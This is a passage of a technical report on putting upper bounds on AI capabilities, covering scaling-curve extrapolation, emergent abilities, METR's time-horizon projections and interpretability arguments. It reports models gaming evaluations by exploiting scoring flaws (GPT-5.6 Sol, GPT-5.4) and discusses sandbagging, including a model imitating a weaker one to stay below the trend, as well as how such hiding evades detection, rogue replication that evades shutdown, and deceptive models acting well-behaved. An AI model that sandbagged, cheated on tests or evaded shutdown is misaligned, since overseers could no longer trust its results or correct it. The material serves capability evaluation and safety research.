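An error of 27 points would make most upper bounds useless. When the team let the network learn from a tenth of the larger model's own results, typical errors fell to 8 and 17 points, so even a little direct testing helps. Ye and colleagues also found that their network often predicted scores that were too high, and predicted some abilities that never appeared. Overestimates are the safer kind of error for an upper bound, but these came from a few badly predicted cases in a different experiment, so they don't show that predictions for larger models are usually too high.

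Lourie and colleagues re-examined the curves for 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. A curve's shape could also depend on small choices by the researchers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores rose and fell while another group's followed a clean line, although both had trained models on the same text. One difference between the two setups was the number of answer choices. Better methods may make these curves more reliable, but for now a developer has to show that the particular task scales predictably in its own setup.

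Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 models by hiding the newer ones and predicting the best scores on six benchmarks. Forecasts made directly from training compute had a typical error of 12 points. The best method used release dates to predict a combined score for general ability, then used that score to predict benchmark results, with a typical error of 8 points. METR's forecasts of time horizons are also projections over time. Some of the test periods in Pimpale and colleagues' study were only two months long, so these errors show little about forecasts that look further ahead.

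### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Extrapolating from a fitted line fails most seriously when an ability is absent in every small model and present in a large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute about such cases. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, in which models perform at chance until they reach a certain scale and then do much better. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers.

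Suppose an answer has ten words and the model gets a mark only if all ten are right. As its accuracy on each word rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If all abilities that seem to appear suddenly were like this, evaluators could anticipate the dangerous ones by measuring accuracy on each word.

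Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. For example, an exploit with one wrong step usually doesn't work. They also found sudden improvement on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

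Newer work suggests that chance plays a large part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that had not. By choosing the seed, the team could make performance either rise smoothly with model size or jump suddenly. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error.

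The researchers found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each one differently, and continued training them on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Some copies scored almost zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the copies consistently scored about as well as guessing or better. So larger size raised the chance of learning the skill. On the synthetic tasks, that chance rose gradually with size even where the curve for a single seed jumped.

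Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the jumps during training in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. On a task of repeating a sequence, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes. In the run they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, several attention heads learned which earlier words to attend to. Transplanting those attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump recovered most of the performance. A model that fails a task completely may therefore be missing only a small part of what the task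 requires.

These were small models and simple tasks, and training a very large model dozens of times to see whether the pattern holds there would be too expensive. If it does hold, an ordinary prediction interval is misleading. Suppose a training run of a given size has a 30% chance of producing a model with a dangerous skill, and that a model with the skill succeeds 80% of the time while a model without it never succeeds. The average success rate is 24%, but every model scores close to either 80% or 0%. A developer who had trained four smaller models, each with the same 30% chance, would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing only zeros. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters have to predict separately how likely a model is to learn the skill and how well it performs if it does. That requires several training runs at each small size, and most studies have only one.

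### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the point at which a larger model acquires an ability when all the smaller models still perform at about chance level. Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning examples make it appear in weaker models still. It works like this:

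1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its pretraining, and use each copy's loss as the measure of how advanced it is.
2. Fine-tune each copy on the task, several times, with different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which the score begins to rise above its floor.
4. Fit a curve to show how this point moves as the number of examples changes.
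5. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

For a model with loss $L$ and $D$ fine-tuning examples, the score is flat until the loss falls to a point $E(D)$ and then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max\big(E(D) - L,\, 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

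The team fitted the values of $A$, $B$, $C$, $k$ and $\alpha$ together, and they are unrelated to those in the formula for loss.

The team used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to copies of the smallest, which scored close to chance, and checked the prediction against the two larger ones. They measured error in nats, the usual unit of loss, and counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true point. The last column below shows how much more computing it took to train the first model with the ability than to train the most advanced model in the earliest successful fit.

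| Task | Error in nats | 90% range of the error | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.022 | 0.004 to 0.170 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 0.011 to 0.055 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.045 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 0.030 to 0.121 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions succeeded with the full data, but they could fail badly with slightly less. When the team left out the most advanced copy of the small model, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The uncertainty estimate gave no useful warning, because 90% of its plausible answers were off by 0.86 to 1.80 nats. Someone making a real forecast might not notice the error, because they wouldn't have the larger models to check against. The team also reports the size of each error but not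 its direction. For an upper bound, predicting that an ability will appear later than it does is far worse than predicting that it will appear earlier.

On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems on the first attempt. Researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but nobody has checked this forecast. That point was only 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, so an error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in the predicted size.

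Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can predict only up to four times ahead in training compute, far short of the 1,000 times that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on an ability that smaller models already showed. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the point at which an ability appears. It may bring out abilities the models already have, or it may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused. They think the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

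The predicted point applies to people who only prompt the model. Someone who can fine-tune will get the ability from a weaker model. If an inability claim has to cover fine-tuning, the evaluator should stop at step 4 and read off $E(D)$ for the number of examples the attacker could collect. This also avoids extrapolating to almost no examples, the riskiest part of the calculation.

### What the line inherits from its points

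Each smaller model's score is itself a lower bound on what that model can do, because better elicitation might have raised it. If the developer elicited all the models equally badly, the trend line through their scores is too low, even if it fits them perfectly.

With the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%, a rise of about 1.2 in log-odds. If better elicitation raised every model in the invented example by the same amount, the largest of the five would succeed 27% of the time instead of 10%. The prediction for the next model would rise from 29% to 57%, with an interval from 41% to 73%. The dangerous level of 50%, which was above the original interval, would be inside the new one, even though the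 scatter around the line would be the same. If larger models also gain more from good scaffolds than small ones do, the slope is wrong too.

Comparing good and bad elicitation doesn't always reveal the problem. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores of 55% with simple elicitation and 66% with the best available. This gap was much smaller than on SWE-bench, and they think that is probably because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A developer can reduce the problem by fine-tuning every model on the task before fitting the line, but the trained scores then have to meet all the conditions for a trained upper bound.

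The second step of the argument, that the larger model lies on the same curve, fails when the training method changes. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to models that had improved mainly through more pretraining, and they warn that models trained to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1, might progress faster than predicted. Their measure of training compute excludes the later stages of training and the compute a model uses while it answers. To apply the argument to a reasoning model, a developer needs smaller models that went through the same training stages, including the same kind of reinforcement learning. Snell and colleagues also warn that their curves may not apply to models with a different architecture or models trained on another model's outputs.

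For rare and dangerous skills, small models may show no trend to extrapolate. If all five small models score zero, their scores fit both a line that stays flat and one that starts to rise at the next size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over the number of queries instead of the size of the model. They estimate the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger, which let them forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method helps predict what one model will do under heavier use, but it doesn't provide the data needed to extrapolate to a larger model.

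### A score below the trend

The same curve can also help detect sandbagging. If the larger model in the invented example scored 5%, well below the predicted 17% to 44%, the developer would have reason to suspect that it was holding back, or at least that something had gone wrong with the elicitation. A model might find it hard to hide an ability without leaving a dip in the curve, because it would have to predict roughly what score evaluators expect and then match it. If it held back on only a few tasks, those tasks would stand out from its other results, while ordinary training would be more likely to remove a habit of holding back on many.

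The check works only as well as the prediction. A model that could succeed 40% of the time might score 18% and stay inside the prediction interval, and a wider interval would let a larger shortfall go unnoticed. For some skills, such as fooling a probe, nobody knows what score to expect. Even if every prediction is sound, 2.5% of scores from models that aren't holding back will fall below a 95% interval and raise false alarms. And if the earlier models were holding back too, the trend already includes their low scores.

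A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did in the auditing game, is harder to detect because none of its scores stands out from the others. Its scores can still fall below the trend for its size, but evaluators can notice this only if they know how much computing went into the model and have comparable models. Outside testers often have neither. Even a developer with all that information would have trouble detecting a model that imitated one only slightly weaker than itself, because its scores would look like those of a training run that had turned out a little worse than expected.

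## Projecting an upper bound forward in time

Outside testers who don't know how much computing power went into a model can instead plot scores against release dates and extend the trend to models that don't exist yet. METR did this in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. A dangerous model can cause harm before its release, so METR tried to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, could do over the next six months.

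### What a time horizon measures

METR extended a trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure to express a model's abilities in human terms. METR calculates it like this:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed. Where no reliable times exist, use an estimate.
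2. Have an AI agent attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes people.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5. At 80% reliability, the new model's horizon was only about 30 minutes.

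The curve is a straight line in log-odds. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the time a task takes people, the chance of success $p$ follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\ln\frac{h}{t}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR expects a model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter of its 50% horizon. That makes $b$ equal to 1, and the formula becomes

$$p = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

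A model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would then complete about a quarter of the tasks that take people eight hours, and more than one in ten of those that take twenty. An upper bound on the time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model cannot do longer tasks. Repeated attempts would help with only some of them, though. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

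The interval leaves out error in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters more for METR's projection than for its trend line, because an upper bound depends on the level of the horizon as well as its growth.

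### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

METR used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats, and redoing the calculation on each one. The projection had three steps:

1. In each sample, estimate two things together: the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years.
2. Extend the growth from that horizon, but start the clock 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
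3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the results.

For sample $j$, with horizon $h_j$ and doubling time $d_j$ in days, the projected horizon $n$ days after release is

$$h_j(n) = h_j \cdot 2^{(n+60)/d_j}$$

The two estimates should be considered together because both depend on the same tasks. A sample with unusually easy tasks raises the older models' horizons as well as the new model's.

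METR projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Starting from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, doubling every seven months (the long-run rate in METR's original work) would give about 5 hours by mid-April, and doubling every four months (the more recent rate) would give about 9 hours. The rest is an allowance for uncertainty. METR then adopted a working limit of 20 hours because it thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below that.

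The trend's growth rate is disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). If growth has sped up recently, a rate fitted to several years of data is too low, and so is the bound projected from it. The commentary also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

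Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to expect an error in the other direction. In his analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate fitted partly to the easier range below 30 minutes would make the bound too high, which is safer than making it too low.

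### From the limit to "low risk"

METR was concerned with two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently and evades attempts to shut it down. Its argument that neither was close runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's models stay on trend, so for the next six months their 50% horizon is below 20 hours.
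2. Such models would fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as recreating an old video game by playing it, and more than a fifth of the time on many day-long tasks.
3. Agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks.
4. Both dangers would require much greater reliability than this.

The fourth premise is strongest for research. If checking and correcting the AI's code takes a fraction $r$ of the time needed to write it by hand, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/r$. METR thinks $r$ is likely to be above 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that hardly need checking.

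For the third premise, METR pointed to agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In its early 2025 study, AI tools also gave experienced programmers little or no gain in speed. Newer figures support the premise too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's simplified curve also fits this work, the agents' horizon on it rose from a little under an hour to between two and a half and three hours. By comparison, METR's lowest figure for an OpenAI model that summer was 11.3 hours.

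These figures also imply a doubling about every four months, much like the benchmark trend. If so, the gap between benchmarks and real work delays dangerous capabilities but doesn't slow their growth. Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. The calculation here covers 50% reliability over a longer period, so both it and Naam's argument could be right.

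### What METR took on trust

METR tested the model through OpenAI's own interface, and some of what its argument needed only OpenAI could know. It therefore sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and it summarised the answers in its report:

| What the argument needs | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide anything relevant | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
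| The model is not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | The measured abilities fit the growth in training computing, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning of GPT-5 harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers see | No known evidence contradicted the core results, and OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
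| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage tests or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, or let it handle critical security functions without some human oversight |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | Confidential information |

METR states that it did not verify these answers and assumed they were true. The third answer bears most directly on elicitation, because METR's score comes close to the model's best only if OpenAI had no better method in-house. Readers can't assess the last answer. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything, and says that what it learned later justified the 20 hours, but it can't publish that information.

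OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says the review was for confidentiality and did not lead it to change any conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. A false assurance would do more damage here than in an ordinary test report, because the projection multiplies any error in the starting value.

### Checks on the starting value

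METR looked for ways in which it could have underestimated the model. Seven tasks were faulty, for example because they required tools the agent lacked. An automated monitor also flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reviewers confirmed 14, and METR counted those as failures. The table gives the horizon under other choices. Its last column raises the projection in proportion to the horizon, a rough calculation that METR did not make.

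| What changes | 50% horizon | Projection for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Leave out the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
| Count cheating runs as successes | about 3 h 48 min | about 19 h |
| Both | about 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

METR did not think any of these changes would alter its conclusions, and pointed out that looking for faults only in failed runs can only raise the score. That is a fair reason to prefer the first row as a best estimate. But an upper bound should include the plausible errors that raise the figure, and the 20-hour limit has room for either of these but not both.

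Other scaffolds did not raise the score. OpenAI's own Codex software, which METR could not run on exactly the same tasks, gave a horizon of under an hour. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tested the model on two projects that would each take a programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, counting attempts by an early version of it. Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

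The evidence against sandbagging was weaker. METR expected the model to recognise its tests easily. Manual review and a monitor that had caught 79% of planted examples found no sign that the model was holding back in 81 records of its reasoning. None of the checks involved fine-tuning the model on the tasks, the method that had worked best against planted sandbagging. METR also had little time. OpenAI reported a possible bug in the test version on 12 November, and METR then reran its evaluation and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th.

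As a last check, METR roughly estimated the longest horizon its test suite could measure by imagining a composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR says that picking the luckiest agent for each task inflates this estimate. The projected 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore already near the limit of what METR could have measured. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that autumn, most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already do many of them.

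### What happened next

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This shifted the scale, so by April METR's figure for GPT-5 was about 3 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes, although the model was the same. If the projection shifted in the same proportion, it would be 17 or 18 hours on the new scale.

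These are METR's later measurements of leading models, all on the new suite:

| Model | Developer | Published in 2026 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February | about 12 h (interval 5 to 66 h) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April | 5.7 h, or 13 h if cheating counts as success |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | May | at least 16 h |
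| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h, depending on how cheating counts |

The figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those for GPT-5.4 come from Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news item that deserves less weight.

OpenAI's public models stayed below the projection through April 2026, even if GPT-5.4's cheating runs count as successes. Anthropic's models did better. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview may have passed the projected figure for April, depending on how the old scale converts to the new. METR's conclusion relied on a trend fitted only to OpenAI's models, so it was not a bound on the whole industry.

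It is impossible to say whether the bound held inside OpenAI, because METR does not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. METR published its evaluation in late June, and by its 60-day allowance OpenAI could have had a similar model in late April. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and the estimate depends on how the cheating runs are counted. According to R&D World, METR's usual rule of counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, which is below the projection. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates to nearly seven working weeks.

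The usual rule is to score a run that cheated as a failure. This is sensible for comparing models, because the model did not do the task in that run, but it is a poor rule for an upper bound. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, and scoring the run as a failure assumes that it can't, when the test was meant to find out whether it can.

### A break in the trend

METR had warned that its projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the findings. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the development of better AI.) When METR plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, the line became about twice as steep from around October 2025, about when METR was making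 its projection. The plausible range for the increase was 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only with three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the causes, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

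A speed-up of this size would have invalidated the projection for OpenAI. If time horizons had doubled every two months instead of every four, the central estimate for mid-April 2026 would have been about 28 hours instead of 9, well past the 20-hour limit even before allowing for uncertainty. This is only an illustration, because METR measured the speed-up at a different company and with a combined benchmark score instead of time horizons. METR's conclusion about research was more robust than its projection, because a doubling in the pace of progress a year later is still far from making researchers ten times faster, although the pace of progress and the speed of researchers are different quantities.

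### When the tests run out

The fitted curve places a model's horizon between the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails. When a model completes nearly every task, few failures remain to limit the estimate, and the upper end of the interval rises sharply. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the one for Sol ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work. A suite that a model has nearly completed therefore still gives a useful lower bound but no longer gives a useful upper one. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

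Longer tasks would restore the upper bound, but people have to do them first. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every four months, the tasks needed a year later would be eight times as long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) described the abilities that METR had tried to bound a year earlier as "getting harder to measure".

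## Evidence from the model's internals and training data

A test puts an upper bound on an ability only while the model still fails some of the tasks, which is why METR's suite stopped providing one. Evidence from the network's internals or its training data doesn't depend on finding harder tasks. Researchers who understood every mechanism in a network could check that no mechanism performs the dangerous task. If they could read a model's knowledge from its activations, they could notice when its answers left something out. A developer who kept the dangerous material out of the training data could argue that the model never learned it.

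These arguments support different claims. A model may fail a task because it lacks knowledge, for example of how a particular virus spreads. It may lack a skill, such as working out a procedure from the facts, in which case it would fail even with a textbook in its prompt. Or it may have both and hold back.

| Argument | Evidence | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | An account of all the network's mechanisms | The model lacks the skill |
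| Detection | Readings of the model's activations | The model is not holding back |
| Provenance | A record of the training data | The model lacks the knowledge |

### Listing everything in the network

Understanding-based evaluation examines how well developers understand the model they have built and why training produced it. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* names the assumption that each kind of test needs, but gives only question marks for this one. He proposed this kind of evaluation to find out whether a model would try to do harm, rather than what it can do. He thinks fine-tuning can usually show whether a model could do a task if it tried, whereas a deceptive model can easily act well-behaved, and training does not penalise the act. Complete understanding would answer both questions, but Hubinger says nobody knows how to measure understanding. In his view, asking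 developers to predict the model's behaviour doesn't work, because they could train a similar model and watch what it does.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) sketches how researchers might understand a network well enough to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such claims cover every possible input, while machine learning normally measures average performance. Nobody can list all the inputs, but a network has a finite number of parts, so Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests that researchers could enumerate a complete set of its features instead. A feature is roughly a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in Arabic. Olah calls the proposal vague and highly speculative.

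The name for this strategy is enumerative safety, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to weapons. If researchers could identify all of a network's components, even basic descriptions might show that none of them relates to bioweapons, so the model probably couldn't teach anyone to make one. The argument has four steps:

1. The list contains every component that the network uses.
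2. The descriptions are good enough for researchers to recognise a dangerous component.
3. Harmless components cannot combine to do the dangerous task.
4. No component on the list is dangerous, so the model cannot do the task.

### How much the lists leave out

The first step is hard because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which works as long as few features are active at once. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Leaving out a constant, the result is

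$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, $d_i$ is the direction for entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is, which is usually zero. The error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Someone who inspects every entry has still not looked at the error.

Researchers test how much the error matters by replacing $x$ with the rebuilt version and running the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that when a team at OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth as much compute. For GPT-2 small, performance fell by 10% with a dictionary trained on text from the task in question and by 40% with one trained on general text. These experiments date from 2024, and later dictionaries may be better. But even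 a small rise in loss would not show that the error is unimportant, because a rare skill could be represented entirely in the error and hardly affect the average loss.

The method also probably misses some kinds of structure systematically, because Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that much of the error's size and direction can be predicted from the original activations. Some researchers add the error back as an extra component, which restores the network's behaviour but leaves everything the method missed in one unlabelled component. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but at the extreme it would have one entry for every piece of text and explain nothing.

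A dictionary's contents also depend on the text researchers use to train it. The model being studied could refuse harmful requests, but dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally had no good entry for refusal, while those trained on chat conversations did. A dangerous skill that rarely shows up in ordinary text could be missing from a dictionary for the same reason.

A rough calculation shows how little "we found no such feature" may prove. Suppose the skill uses $k$ features, any one of which researchers would recognise, and the dictionary contains each of them with probability $c$, independently of the others. The chance of finding none of them in a model that has the skill is

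$$(1-c)^k$$

A Google DeepMind researcher who works on such dictionaries notes, in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that Anthropic's team thought there might be orders of magnitude more features than its dictionary of 34 million entries had found. If that means a hundred times more, $c$ is about 1%. With $k = 10$, a search would then find nothing 90% of the time even though the model had the skill. To reduce that miss rate to 5%, $c$ would have to be about 26%. The independence assumption also makes the search look more reliable than it is, because the features of a rare skill would tend to be missing together. If they were all present or all absent, $c$ would have to be 95% to reach the same 5% miss rate.

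The second step can go wrong in both directions. Researchers often describe a component by looking at the text that activates it most, which may not reveal what the network uses it for. A component that responds to text about bioweapons may exist only because the model has learned to recognise the subject and refuse. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues say that features that only recognise deception may be hard to tell from mechanisms that cause it. So neither finding a suspicious feature nor failing to find one proves whether a model has the skill.

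### Harmless parts that make a dangerous whole

Even a complete and well-labelled list of features would leave the third step, which is to work out what the model can do by combining them. The DeepMind researcher's essay imagines a network that represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. Those six features can describe nine coloured shapes, so the network can represent a green triangle even though no feature on the list is labelled "green triangle". A list of 34 million features contains about 578 trillion pairs, and a skill may need far more than two features.

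Hacking is a realistic example. Exploiting a buffer overflow takes some knowledge of C, some arithmetic and the ability to keep trying inputs and observing the results, all of which a programming assistant needs anyway. GPT-4 Turbo combined these skills step by step inside Naptime. A list of the features active during any one step might contain nothing about attacking a computer. On a long task, the skill depends partly on the loop of model, notes and tools, which a list of the network's parts doesn't describe.

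Some knowledge may not correspond to a feature. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the essay points out that a collection of circuits and rules of thumb could make a chess program move its knights legally without the program representing the rule anywhere. Other components, such as a counter that tracks how many times a procedure has run, make sense only to someone who understands the procedure. The essay accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions, but objects to assuming that they represent everything this way. This is one researcher's view, but enumeration depends on that assumption, which nobody has shown to be true.

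Olah gives a relevant example from image recognition, although he uses it to warn about a different method. Image classification networks reliably develop a detector for dog heads. One layer earlier, they have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a simple classifier applied to that layer can find dog heads very accurately. A list of that layer's features may not include dog heads, even though the layer already contains everything needed to recognise one.

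Fine-tuning makes the third step even harder, because the list describes only the current weights. If the elicitation budget includes training, researchers also have to show that modest training could not connect the parts. Sharkey and colleagues cite research suggesting that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to representations a model already has. If that is right, a little training would be unlikely to teach the skill to a network that lacked the parts, but a few examples might be enough for one that had them all.

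Sharkey and colleagues conclude that strong claims of this kind need substantial progress in finding and describing components, though weaker claims about specific behaviours may be possible sooner. Proofs based on such understanding so far cover only toy networks. For now, researchers can use it to decide where to look for a skill, but not to show that a large model lacks one.

### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

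Detection needs much less understanding, because a probe only has to extract one kind of information from the activations. Researchers can then compare that information with the model's output.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this approach to ask whether models know more facts than they express. They counted a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. Then

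$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly. A score of 1 means that every right answer beats every wrong one. The advantage of this definition is that the same formula measures what a model expresses and what its activations contain, with only the scoring method changing.

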